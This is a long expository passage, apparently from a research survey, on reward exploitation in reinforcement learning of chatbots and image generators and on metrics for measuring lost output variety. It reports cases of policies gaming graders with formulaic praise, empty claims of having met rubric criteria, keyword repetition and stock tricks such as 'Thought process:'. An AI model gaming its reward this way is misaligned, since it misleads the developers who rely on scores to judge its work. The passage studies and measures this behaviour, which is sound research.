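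Whether the Nerdy reward was wrong is debatable. It was meant to encourage playfulness, and a goblin metaphor is playful. OpenAI grants that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming. The problem was repetition across responses, which a grader cannot detect when it scores each response separately. It can give a later goblin metaphor as much credit as the first, although a reader who has seen several would give it less. The case therefore fits the definition of reward exploitation only if the intended task includes not repeating the same joke in every conversation.

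The goblin metaphors are better described as a stylistic habit than as mode collapse, because one kind of metaphor became more frequent in answers that could otherwise differ in content, length and structure. They still count as formulaic output, because the same words recurred across unrelated prompts. A general measure of variety would probably miss such a habit, since a single word makes up so little of the text. OpenAI found this one because people noticed the word and then counted how often it appeared.

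### Rules against praise

Some developers have written rules against formulaic praise. Their reports show that they considered certain phrases a sign of exploitation, but give much less evidence about what the grader was doing.

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a system in which the model judges its own outputs. For prompts without a checkable answer, the model compares pairs of responses against several sets of criteria. One set, whose stated purpose is to eliminate reward hacking, has two rules. A response must not open with a compliment to the user or the question, such as "Good question!", and it must not explain why it is a good response. A separate check, used in training the model to follow instructions, looks for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction.

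These rules suggest that Moonshot had seen such phrases earn reward, or expected them to. The report omits how common the phrases were and how a judge scored them before the rules existed. The second rule matches what Wang, Shi and colleagues later measured, since a policy that writes "The response meets the rubric criteria" is explaining why its response is good. This makes the suspicion about self-praise credible. The case against flattering openings is weaker, because none of the tested cases involved them.

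Moonshot also warns that the criteria may make the model sound more certain than it should, because they penalise hedging phrases such as "I might be wrong" as well as self-praise.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics. In early runs that focused on a few abilities, the model quickly learned to satisfy particular criteria without really improving. The researchers collected rollouts with unusually high rewards, sorted the recurring patterns into categories and wrote a new rubric to penalise them. In their framework, failing this kind of rubric can cancel the rewards from all the others.

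With the new rubric, the sudden jumps in reward that had made earlier runs unusable became less of a problem, and the researchers could train for longer. This is evidence that the old graders were at fault, because changing the grading changed the outcome. It is less specific than evidence from a regraded sample, because it doesn't show how much reward any one pattern had earned. The search also started from suspicious rewards and looked for repetition afterwards, so it shows that some exploits recur, but not how often recurring text is an exploit.

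*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) calls this kind of behaviour surface pattern matching, in which a policy repeats a rubric's keywords without doing the work, for example by writing "I have ensured safety". Shan and Shao present the broader idea of exploiting the wording of criteria as their own synthesis of the literature, not as an established finding.

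### Older cases, mostly retold

Three older examples come up often in discussions of reward exploitation. The evidence for them is thinner in retelling than their fame suggests.

The first example is a set of summaries from OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), which trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) reproduces samples from a summariser that OpenAI had over-optimised against a reward model, meaning that training had kept raising the score after it stopped tracking quality. The summaries all followed one template and repeated the same errors, including "postponees", "negatively effecting" and "thoghtwise". One ended with a plea to change a workplace policy "now pls halp".

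The attribution is plausible, because the policy was trained on a known reward model and human readers have no reason to want "thoghtwise" in a summary. The odd spellings also make it unlikely that the texts are alike because the task has one correct form. But the samples alone do not show which features the reward model rewarded. The misspellings might have earned reward directly or been part of a template that did.

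*Mysteries of mode collapse* reports the second example, an anecdote from the researcher Paul Christiano. While Christiano was at OpenAI, the company accidentally over-optimised a language model against a reward for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the story ended in a wedding party, though the prompts all came from a dataset of fiction. Usually the plot led there in a reasonable way, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. As far as Christiano knew, OpenAI didn't investigate further.

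Nobody in this account tested how the sentiment model scored weddings against other happy scenes. The model may have measured sentiment correctly, since weddings are cheerful. In that case, the error was using sentiment as a proxy for everything a reader wants from a story. The wedding parties are also a clear example of similar outputs across different prompts.

The third example is Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), which trained a model with AI feedback based on written principles. According to Shan and Shao, Anthropic observed that over-optimisation led to boilerplate language and overly harsh responses. They cite this as a case of a policy meeting a criterion as worded without serving its purpose. The observation links the boilerplate to excessive training against the feedback, but it does not show which phrases the grader scored too highly.

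### When only the style is known

Sometimes the only evidence of a flawed grader is that a model has a recognisable style and AI judges seem to like it. The scholar Christoph Heilig reported in 2025 that language-model judges rate GPT-5's pseudo-literary prose highly, but this does not establish how GPT-5 acquired the style. Tracing the style to a grader would require knowing which graders OpenAI used in training and how they scored such passages.

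Knowing the rubric isn't enough to trace a formulaic text to a flawed grader. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues used a rubric that asked for plain, restrained narrative and treated any hint of artificiality as a significant failure. Yet in one of their examples, the trained model answers a question about when it felt most alive with a story called "The Moment the Mountain Spoke Back", whose ornate opening includes the phrase "the alpine wind ceased its whisper". Without the story's score or the scores of plainer answers, we can't tell whether the judge rewarded the ornate style or merely failed to remove it.

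A correction to *Mysteries of mode collapse* shows how easily an attribution based on style can be wrong. The post's original title attributed the behaviour of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Asked "are bugs real?", the model gave nearly the same answer each time, that there was no one answer. Asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97. The author thought reinforcement learning was a likely explanation and discussed the behaviour with dozens of people over several months, none of whom questioned that explanation. Multiple credible sources then told the author that OpenAI had not trained the model with RLHF. OpenAI had said only that its method was "similar but slightly different" and used the same human feedback data, and it had not yet published the details.

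## Is the loss of variety in image generators a form of reward exploitation?

Image generators are a better place than chatbots to study whether sameness comes from a grader's errors, because researchers who train them mostly use public graders that anyone can test. The graders that shape a chatbot's style are usually secret.

Most current image generators are diffusion or flow models, which turn random noise into a picture over a series of steps. Reinforcement learning works much as it does for text: updates favour the steps that led to higher-scoring images. The usual graders are reward models such as PickScore and HPS, which are trained on people's choices between images. Other graders check a single property, such as whether an object detector finds the requested objects.

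Too much reinforcement learning gives a generator's images a recognisable look. One over-optimised generator produced nearly the same face and expression from the same viewpoint each time it was asked for a cute, beautiful young woman. Others make everything smooth, glossy and overexposed. The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues also lists grid patterns, oversaturated colours and duplicated objects.

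Researchers disagree about what to call the loss of variety. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) used "reward hacking" for a generator that loses all its diversity. Wang, Tian and colleagues list mode collapse as a form of reward hacking, but also call it a structural tendency of the objective. If so, mode collapse could occur even with a perfect grader.

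### The case for calling it exploitation

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, call this loss of variety Preference Mode Collapse and define it as "a specific form of reward hacking". They argue that every reward model has biases, and that training pushes the generator towards whatever style those biases favour. In their example, the generator responds to a prompt for minimalism with an oily, over-rendered picture, which the reward model HPS scores highly even though a human gives it a low score. Adding the word "realistic" to the prompt that HPS sees lowers the score of such glossy images.

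DivGenBench measures the loss of variety with 3,200 prompts divided equally between faces, art styles, layouts and tones. The face measure is the average similarity between generated faces. The style measure estimates how much of a collection of real paintings the generator's images can match, compared with how much a sample of real paintings can match. The layout measure compares the positions of objects in several images generated from the same prompt. The tone measure adds up the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast.

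The researchers trained the generator FLUX against HPS with two adaptations of GRPO, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO. They also repeated the DanceGRPO run with a correction to the grader that serves the same purpose as the word "realistic".

| Generator | Similarity of faces (lower is more varied) | Coverage of styles | Spread of layouts | Spread of tones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before training | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
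| Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| DanceGRPO, corrected grader | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |

Flow-GRPO showed the usual pattern of exploitation, raising the HPS score from 0.310 to 0.367 while accuracy on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects in the right arrangement, fell from 0.663 to 0.517. The corrected run is stronger evidence because only the grader changed. Its HPS score rose much less than in the ordinary DanceGRPO run (to 0.319 instead of 0.361), so some of its variety may come from weaker optimisation, but that alone would not explain why it became more varied than the original FLUX in styles, layouts and tones.

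DivGenBench's measurements also support the case for exploitation. Most of its prompts ask for different things, such as a portrait of an elderly South Asian woman and one of a young Latinx man, or a Rococo painting and a Minimalist one. A generator that uses one glossy style for both paintings has failed to follow at least one prompt, and a grader that still gives that picture a high score has scored it wrongly. Only the layout measure compares images made from the same prompt, where every image could be a good answer.

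### The case for blaming the objective

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, ask whether optimising a reward inevitably reduces variety or whether the objective is badly chosen. They blame scoring each image on its own, because the kind of image with the highest average score then crowds out the rest, and nothing in the reward offsets the loss.

Their remedy sorts the images for a prompt into clusters of similar pictures and gives each image a bonus proportional to √(N/n), where N is the number of images and n is the size of the image's cluster. In a set of 16 where 15 images look alike and one is different, √(N/n) is 4 for the different image and about 1.03 for each of the others. The researchers also hold the policy closer to the original model during the early steps of generation, because the first third of the steps accounts for about 66% of the change in variety.

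The DiverseGRPO paper measures variety with DreamSim, a model of how different two images look to people. With PickScore as the grader and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium as the generator, the average DreamSim distance was 0.128 under Flow-GRPO and 0.152 under DiverseGRPO, about 19% higher. The PickScore results were almost equal, at 0.881 and 0.884, so the policy did not need to make its images as similar as it did to score well. The comparison somewhat favors DiverseGRPO because the researchers left the KL penalty out of the baseline.

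Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, argue that the collapse is inherent in reinforcement learning and only partly caused by imperfect rewards. The choice of algorithm also matters. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) compared the standard algorithm PPO with a variant called LOOP. On all four animal prompts, PPO produced the least varied images, while the best LOOP variant achieved both a higher reward and more variety. Because both algorithms used the same aesthetic reward, a flaw in that reward cannot by itself explain the difference.

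### Two problems with two remedies

*GARDO* describes reduced variety as a consequence of reward hacking, but uses a separate remedy for each. It limits hacking by applying a KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images that rank much higher on the training grader than on two other graders. To preserve variety, it multiplies the advantage of each image with an above-average score by that image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group. Images with below-average scores get no boost, so the policy isn't rewarded for making pictures that are merely odd.

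The researchers tested the remedy for hacking alone and together with the remedy for collapse. The original generator had a variety score of 21.84, based on the average distance between images in a group. Training it on GenEval with ordinary GRPO reduced the score to 15.6. With the remedy for hacking, the score was 19.98, and with both remedies it was 24.95. When the task was to render legible text, the scores after training were 18.15 with ordinary GRPO, 19.89 with the remedy for hacking and 21.60 with both.

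The remedy for hacking therefore recovered about 70% of the lost variety on one task and 47% on the other. Those shares don't measure how much of the loss came from exploitation, because a KL penalty tends to preserve variety whether or not the grader is wrong.

### What graders reward in a single image

If grader errors cause the common look, they should be visible when a grader scores one image at a time. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro with four rewards: HPS; Grounding DINO, an object detector; ORM, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt; and a combination of HPS and Grounding DINO.

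The researchers also gave the individual graders 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but only one had visible artefacts.

| Reward | What recurred in training | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Flawed image scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | Vivid backgrounds, oversaturated colours | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Grounding DINO | Simple scenes centred on objects | 46 | 143 | 13 |
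| ORM | Simple scenes centred on objects | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | Oversaturated colours | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Structural faults, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head, appeared under all four rewards. The pair test suggests that the graders mostly failed to penalise such faults, rather than giving them higher scores. HPS did little better than chance, and the other two usually gave both images the same score. Failing to penalise a duplicated limb is still a grader error, because the fault is in the image being scored.

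HPS training raised the smaller Janus-Pro model's realism score, as judged by GPT-4o, from 0.36 to 0.45, but lowered the larger model's from 0.55 to 0.47. Adding a grader that detects artefacts raised these scores to 0.58 and 0.66. Hong and colleagues did not measure variety, so their results are better evidence that exploitation causes artefacts than that it causes sameness.

The evidence is more direct for the recurring face. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) edited 100 portraits, changing one of 40 attributes at a time. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score in four of five preference models, reaching 0.68 for one version of HPS. The bias probably comes from the human ratings used to train these models. When 47 people ranked faces, they tended to place the more attractive of two real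 photographs higher, even when the instructions asked only about image quality.

Mannering and colleagues also found that optimising for preference scores makes faces younger and more feminine, and can override a request for an unattractive face. This grader error explains why generated faces drift towards one type. It doesn't fully explain near-identical faces, since attractive people don't all look alike.

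### A scorer that is right about every image

Suppose a user asks for a photo of a dog, and a scorer correctly gives every good photo 0.9. Eight photos of different breeds average 0.9, and so do eight photos of the same retriever in the same meadow. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes expected reward as linear in the model's distribution. This means it is an average over single images, with no term for how the images relate to each other.

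The scorer makes no error here and the policy gains nothing by showing only retrievers, so the lack of variety is not exploitation. A user who wanted a choice of dogs is still worse off, but the fault lies in the objective, which leaves out variety.

Real scorers can come close to this case. *CAST* (2026) applied PickScore to 307,772 images from four strong generators and found average scores between 0.887 and 0.907, with little spread. GRPO can magnify these small differences. If four images in a group of eight score 0.90 and four score 0.91, dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 0 and 1. *GARDO* gives this as the reason removing the division reduces exploitation.

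Now suppose the retrievers consistently get the extra 0.01, so that training gradually eliminates the other breeds. If the retriever photos are no better than the rest, the grader has a small bias and the policy is exploiting it. If they are slightly better, every score is correct, and whether this is exploitation depends on the task, as with OpenAI's goblins. The convergence is benign when a user wants one good photo, but when a user wants a range of options, the set has become worse while the score has gone up. That is exploitation, because the policy gains from the reward's failure to measure variety, which correcting individual scores would not fix.

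Rewarding a set of images as a whole can restore variety. *Flow-Map GRPO* (2026) can credit each image with the full set's score minus the set's score without that image. If the set's score depends on variety, another near-identical image receives little credit. Passaro and colleagues instead add a term to each image's reward that depends on the generator's whole distribution. This increased variety by up to 29% over KL-regularised training at the same task reward, without changing how the grader scored individual images.

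Whether a flaw counts as a grader error or an omission depends on what the grader is given to score. When several people in a picture have the same face, the repetition is visible within that one image. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes a method called DisCo that penalises similar faces within a picture and raised the accuracy of producing unique faces from below 50% to 98.6%.

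Sameness can therefore have different causes. If images look alike even though their prompts describe different things, the grader may be overvaluing some feature, and developers can check by changing that feature in single images and rescoring them. If images for one prompt look alike but each is a good answer, it is more likely that the objective does not reward variety. Even an accurate gold grader would not detect that fault if it scored images one at a time.

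The definition Chen and colleagues use counts both situations as reward hacking. Like the similarity measure in *SuperHF*, it makes lost variety a sign of reward hacking by assumption, so a developer who sees variety fall still doesn't know whether any of the grader's scores are wrong.

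## How is output variety measured, and what does each measure miss?

Whether a policy's outputs have become less varied can depend on the measure. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* scored the same models in several ways. Scores based on meaning showed a collapse, but a score based on vocabulary did not. A score based on whether answers contradict each other suggested that the models still made logically distinct claims.

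Every measure of output variety depends on what counts as a difference, which could be wording, grammar, meaning or solution method. It also depends on whether the measure compares outputs from one prompt or many.

### Entropy of the next token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution. The entropy of that distribution is h = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v), summed over every possible next token v. It is 0 bits when one token has probability 1, and 2 bits when four tokens each have probability 1/4. Training software usually logs the average h over all tokens in the rollouts.

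Suppose a policy starts its answer with "Solution", "Answer", "First" or "Well", each with probability 1/4, and then always produces the same nine tokens. The entropy is 2 bits at the first token and 0 at the other nine, so the average is 0.2 bits per token. If the fixed part grows to 39 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 bits, although the policy still has four possible outputs. The entropy of whole outputs, −Σ π(y|x) log₂ π(y|x), is 2 bits in both cases. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, warn that people often call both quantities "policy entropy".

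Token entropy does not account for meaning, so four phrasings of "here is the answer" count as much as four methods of solving the problem. It also does not detect similarity between responses to different prompts.

### Words and phrases

Distinct-n divides the number of different n-word sequences in a set of outputs by the total number of such sequences. The outputs "the answer is 117" and "the answer is 42" contain eight words, five of them different, so distinct-1 is 5/8, or about 0.63. They contain six two-word sequences, four of them different, so distinct-2 is about 0.67.

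Longer texts get lower scores because they have more chances to reuse words. If words are drawn at random from a vocabulary of 1,000, a draw of 100 words contains about 95 different ones on average, for a distinct-1 of 0.95. A draw of 1,000 words from the same vocabulary contains about 632, for a distinct-1 of 0.63. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) found a roughly linear decline with length in real conversations. It corrects for this by dividing the number of different words by the number expected from a random draw, V[1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C], where V is the vocabulary size and C is the text length. In the example, the adjusted score is about 1 at both lengths. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this version as robust and independent of length.

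The adjustment matters in reinforcement learning because training often changes the length of responses, and shorter responses alone can raise distinct-1.

BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of one text's word sequences also appear in another. Self-BLEU averages this score over all pairs of outputs, so a higher value means less variety. The two answers above share three of their four words, two of three two-word sequences and one of two three-word sequences. With sequences of up to three words, their BLEU score is the cube root of 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2, or about 0.63. "It comes to 117" and "the answer is 117" have no two-word sequence in common, so they score 0. Self-BLEU therefore counts a right and a wrong answer as similar when they share most of their wording, and it can miss that two differently worded answers are the same.

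*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) confirmed that measures based on word sequences are poor at detecting variety in content. People detected it substantially better than any automatic measure did. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), measures based on wording worked well on good sentences, but their accuracy fell below 40% on poor ones, while measures based on meaning remained accurate. A policy that exploits its judge by producing random characters, one of the tricks Lyu and colleagues tested, could get a very high distinct-n score.

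Self-repetition is a score better suited to finding stock phrases. An output's score is the natural logarithm of 1 + ΣNᵢ, where Nᵢ is the number of other outputs that contain its i-th four-word sequence. If eight rollouts have only the sequence "Here is the solution" in common, each scores ln 8, or about 2.1. But a rollout that consists only of "Thought process:" is too short to contain a four-word sequence, so eight of these would each score 0, the same as eight rollouts with no four-word sequence in common.

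### Compression and grammatical templates

File compression is a quick way to test for repetition, because programs such as gzip replace repeated text with short references to its earlier occurrence. The compression ratio is the size of all the outputs joined together divided by their compressed size, and a higher ratio means more repetition. If one 500-byte answer compresses to 250 bytes, its ratio is 2. Eight copies of that answer take up 4,000 bytes but might compress to 300, a ratio of about 13.

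*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) calculated this and other scores for news summaries by six language models. The compression ratio agreed closely with most scores based on word sequences and was much faster to compute. It was 2.72 for the model StableLM and 2.28 for summaries by journalists, but StableLM's summaries were about two and a half times as long. To remove the effect of length, the researchers cut every summary to the length of the shortest. The models' summaries still had higher compression ratios than the human ones. But by self-BLEU, StableBeluga and Mistral looked the most repetitive before the cut, and Llama-2 and StableLM did afterwards. The researchers conclude that scores for texts of different lengths are not meaningfully comparable.

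Gzip can also miss repetition, such as a phrase that occurs once in each of many very long rollouts, because it looks back only about 32,000 bytes. A low ratio doesn't mean that text is unpredictable, either. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports the inverse ratio, compressed size over original size, which was 0.587 for machine text and 0.541 for human text. By that measure the machine text was less repetitive, yet it was more predictable to the language model GPT-2.

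Outputs with different words can still follow the same grammatical pattern. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) replaced each word with a tag for its part of speech and searched for templates, which are sequences of four to eight tags that recur throughout a set of texts. The phrases "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word "a", but both become determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun. The template rate is the share of texts that contain at least one template. A second score is the average number of templates per text divided by the average text length.

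On average, 95% of the models' film-review summaries contained a template six tags long, compared with 38% of human texts. For OLMo-7B, the rate stayed between about 96% and 98% across a range of sampling settings, so choosing words more randomly did not remove the common structure.

A high template rate can come from the genre, though. In reviews of medical evidence, which follow a standard form, 83% of human texts contained a template, close to the 88% for models. A model can also learn templates before reinforcement learning, since about three quarters of OLMo's templates were among the most common sequences in a sample of its pretraining data.

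### Distances between meanings

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The simplest embedding-based measure of variety is the average distance between pairs of outputs, where distance is usually 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. Paraphrases such as "it comes to 117" and "the answer is 117" count as similar under this measure, provided that the embedding model gives them similar vectors.

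Average distance becomes less sensitive to lost variety as the number of kinds of output grows. Suppose a policy's outputs fall evenly into unrelated kinds, with a distance of 0 within each kind and 1 between kinds. The average distance between two random outputs is then 0.5 for two kinds, 0.75 for four, and 0.875 for eight. A policy that starts with many kinds can therefore lose half of them with little change in the average.

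*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) proposes a measure that avoids this problem. It starts from a table K of the similarities between n outputs, where each output has a similarity of 1 with itself. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, the score is exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ). Suppose a policy produces four outputs, two identical ones of each of two kinds, with a similarity of 0 between the kinds. The eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, so the score is 2. The score can be read as the effective number of different outputs, and in the example with two, four and eight kinds it is 2, 4 and 8.

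The Vendi score also reflects how features combine. Suppose answers come in two layouts and use two methods, and two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match in both respects, 0.5 if they match in one and 0 if they match in neither. One policy always writes factoring as a list and the quadratic formula as prose, and uses each equally often. Another uses all four combinations of layout and method equally often. The average distance between answers is 0.5 for both policies, but the Vendi score is 2 for the first and about 2.83 for the second.

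Measured variety still depends on how similarity is defined. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 embedding-based measures on simulated data and on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, and how far apart the topics were. Average distance, the most common measure in earlier work, performed about half as well on real sentences as on simulated data, and the Vendi score outperformed it on both. A measure called graph entropy performed best overall.

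None of the 21 measures responded to only one of the three properties, so a drop in the score could mean that a policy has abandoned some kinds of answer, that it now favours one kind, or that the kinds have become more similar. Results also depended on the embedding model: average distance detected uneven topics poorly with one model and well with another. An embedding trained to capture writing style could not measure variety in topic, so developers need different embeddings to check for a verbal tic and for a loss of content. The benchmark used single sentences, so its rankings may not hold for long rollouts.

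### Counting solutions

On reasoning tasks, the most important loss of variety may be a loss of methods. Yu and colleagues group a policy's correct solutions to a problem by their core strategy and calculate the effective number of solutions, N = exp(H), where H is the entropy of the distribution over strategies, in natural units. If four of eight correct solutions to the integer-pair problem use factoring, two use the quadratic formula and two check every case, N is about 2.83. If, after training, seven use factoring and one uses the quadratic formula, N falls to about 1.46. The policy then keeps about 52% of its original variety, even if all eight solutions are worded differently.

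Yu and colleagues trained models of two sizes on mathematics problems using six reinforcement learning methods. Every trained model they could assess lost some variety, retaining between 84% and nearly 100% of its effective number of solutions. Models that retained more variety tended to solve more problems at least once in 64 attempts, but the comparison covers only six smaller and five larger models.

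Counting distinct strategies requires someone to decide when two solutions use the same one, and a reliable way to identify correct solutions. If the training grader judged correctness and accepted "Thought process:", the count would include that trick as a solution. Yu and colleagues therefore used a separate judge, checked against human labels, to assess whether the reasoning was valid. The count also ignores style, so a policy could open every solution with the same sentence and still get a perfect score.

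### Variety within and across prompts

Applied to a pool of outputs, the measures above ignore which prompt each output came from. Mutual information brings the prompts back in. Let X be a prompt picked at random from a batch and Z the policy's output for it. Write p(z|x) for the probability of an output given its prompt and p(z) for its average probability over all prompts. Mutual information, I(X;Z), is the average of log₂[p(z|x)/p(z)]. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference, so

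I(X;Z) = average of log₂ p(z|x) − average of log₂ p(z).

By the definition of entropy, the average of log₂ p(z|x) is −H(Z|X), where H(Z|X) is the entropy within a prompt. The average of log₂ p(z) is −H(Z), where H(Z) is the total entropy. Substituting and rearranging gives

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X).

Total variety is therefore the sum of what an output reveals about its prompt and what still varies once the prompt is known.

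In a simple example, four prompts are equally likely. One policy has four canned answers and picks one at random whatever the prompt. Each answer has a probability of 1/4 both for any given prompt and overall, so the entropy within a prompt and the total entropy are both 2 bits, and the mutual information between prompt and answer is 0. A second policy gives each prompt its own fixed answer. The entropy within a prompt is 0, but each answer still makes up a quarter of all outputs, so the total entropy and the mutual information are both 2 bits. In a third case, a trick has replaced half of the second policy's answers.

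| Policy | Entropy within a prompt | Information about the prompt | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four canned answers, picked at random for every prompt | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| One fixed answer for each of four prompts | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| The same fixed answers, but half of all outputs are "Thought process:" | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |

In a large pool of outputs, each answer would make up a quarter under both the canned policy and the fixed-answer policy, so distinct-n, compression or a Vendi score on the pooled text could not distinguish them. The third row is more worrying because the trick now accounts for half the outputs, yet total entropy hasn't changed and entropy within a prompt has risen. Only the mutual information has fallen. Wang, Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this result in *RAGEN-2*. If a share α of outputs comes to follow a template that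 does not depend on the prompt, mutual information falls to at most 1 − α times its previous value.

### Template collapse

Wang, Gui and colleagues use the two terms of the identity, entropy within a prompt and mutual information, to define four regimes of reasoning. In diverse reasoning, both are high. Compressed reasoning has low entropy but high mutual information, like the policy with one fixed answer per prompt. Template collapse has high entropy but low mutual information, like the policy with canned answers. In low-entropy collapse, both are low, as when a policy gives the same reply to every prompt.

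Exact mutual information is impractical to calculate for long texts, so the researchers use a retrieval test. They take P prompts and several samples of reasoning for each. For every sample, they use the policy to calculate the probability of that text after each of the P prompts, then match the sample to the prompt that gives the highest probability. If the reasoning doesn't depend on the prompt, the share of correct matches approaches 1/P, which is 1.56% for 64 prompts. With the four prompts above, 25% of matches would be correct for the canned answers and 100% for the fixed ones. A continuous version takes the sample's log-probability per token under its own prompt and subtracts its log-probability per token under an equal mixture of all P prompts. This difference approaches zero in template collapse.

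The training tasks included mathematics, online shopping, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice. In ordinary runs, retrieval accuracy fell before the success rate did, while entropy within a prompt stayed high. Format checks would have missed the problem, since some runs produced almost perfectly formatted responses with low mutual information.

They then compared runs with different entropy bonuses, KL penalties and rules for selecting prompts. A standardised version of the continuous measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success. For the entropy measures, the correlation was between −0.11 and −0.14, so higher entropy went with slightly worse performance. A correlation of +0.39 is too weak to judge a single run by, and part of it may come from the selection rule, which the researchers designed to improve both reasoning and performance.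 The correlation is also with task success, not exploitation.

*RAGEN-2* attributes template collapse to low reward variance, which can let regularisation dominate the updates. The reward's contribution to an update is at most a constant times the standard deviation of reward among a prompt's rollouts. To test this explanation, the researchers sorted Sokoban prompts by reward variance at each step and trained four models, one on each quarter of the sorted prompts.

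| Prompts used for training | Success rate | Mutual-information score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest reward variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Mutual information falls steadily as reward variance falls, and success falls sharply after the second quarter, but entropy follows neither trend. Training only on the prompts with the most reward variance also helped, raising peak success on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9% with the algorithm PPO. It can lower success when reward variance differs little between prompts, as on FrozenLake with GRPO, where success fell by 3 percentage points.

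This is good evidence that reward variance matters, but the case against regularisation is weaker. A KL penalty pulls the policy towards a reference model whose outputs vary with the prompt, so it is unclear why the penalty should favour templates. In additional plots, runs with KL or entropy regularisation kept their mutual information, while the unfiltered baseline lost it.

Template collapse can be a training artefact even when the grader scores every attempt correctly. In Sokoban, the reward comes from the rules of the game, with points for pushing boxes onto targets and for finishing the puzzle. Rewards can still be uniform because the policy fails a puzzle every time or solves it every time. An exploited grader can also make rewards uniform by rewarding a trick in all eight rollouts in a group. A retrieval score near chance is therefore a reason to examine the grader, but it doesn't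 show that the grader is flawed.

A response can also score high without good reasoning, because one that restates the question and then recites boilerplate is easy to match to its prompt. Wang, Shi and colleagues found empty claims of success that named each question's topic, and these might well have passed the retrieval test. If a developer adds any measure of variety to the reward, the policy may learn to exploit that as well.

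### Healthy readings and false alarms

A fall in entropy can be good or bad news depending on which outputs disappeared. Yu and colleagues separate the possibilities by splitting the entropy of whole outputs according to the reward R, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

H(Y|x) = H(R|x) + p₊ H(Y|R=1, x) + p₋ H(Y|R=0, x).

Here p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of success and failure. Suppose half of a policy's outputs are correct, spread evenly over four solutions, and the other half are spread evenly over 16 wrong answers. The entropy is 1 + ½ × 2 + ½ × 4 = 4 bits. After one training run, every output is correct and all four solutions remain equally common, so the entropy is 2 bits. After a different run from the same starting policy, half the outputs are still wrong, spread evenly over four answers, and the correct half all use one solution. The entropy is 1 + ½ × 0 + ½ × 2, which is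 also 2 bits. Entropy therefore falls by the same amount whether training removes every error and keeps all four solutions, or loses three of the solutions and leaves the error rate unchanged.

GTPO, one of the training methods tested, drove token entropy close to zero early in training. Single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 still rose, from 48.6% to 61.0% for the smaller model and from 36.0% to 71.0% for the larger one. But the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 92.8% to 85.6% for the smaller model and from 94.8% to 89.6% for the larger one. Each result comes from one training run, so small differences between methods may be chance. In all 12 models compared, failed responses had higher token entropy than successful responses to the same questions, and the difference was clear in 10. Entropy can therefore fall because a model makes fewer mistakes, even when the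 reward is sound.

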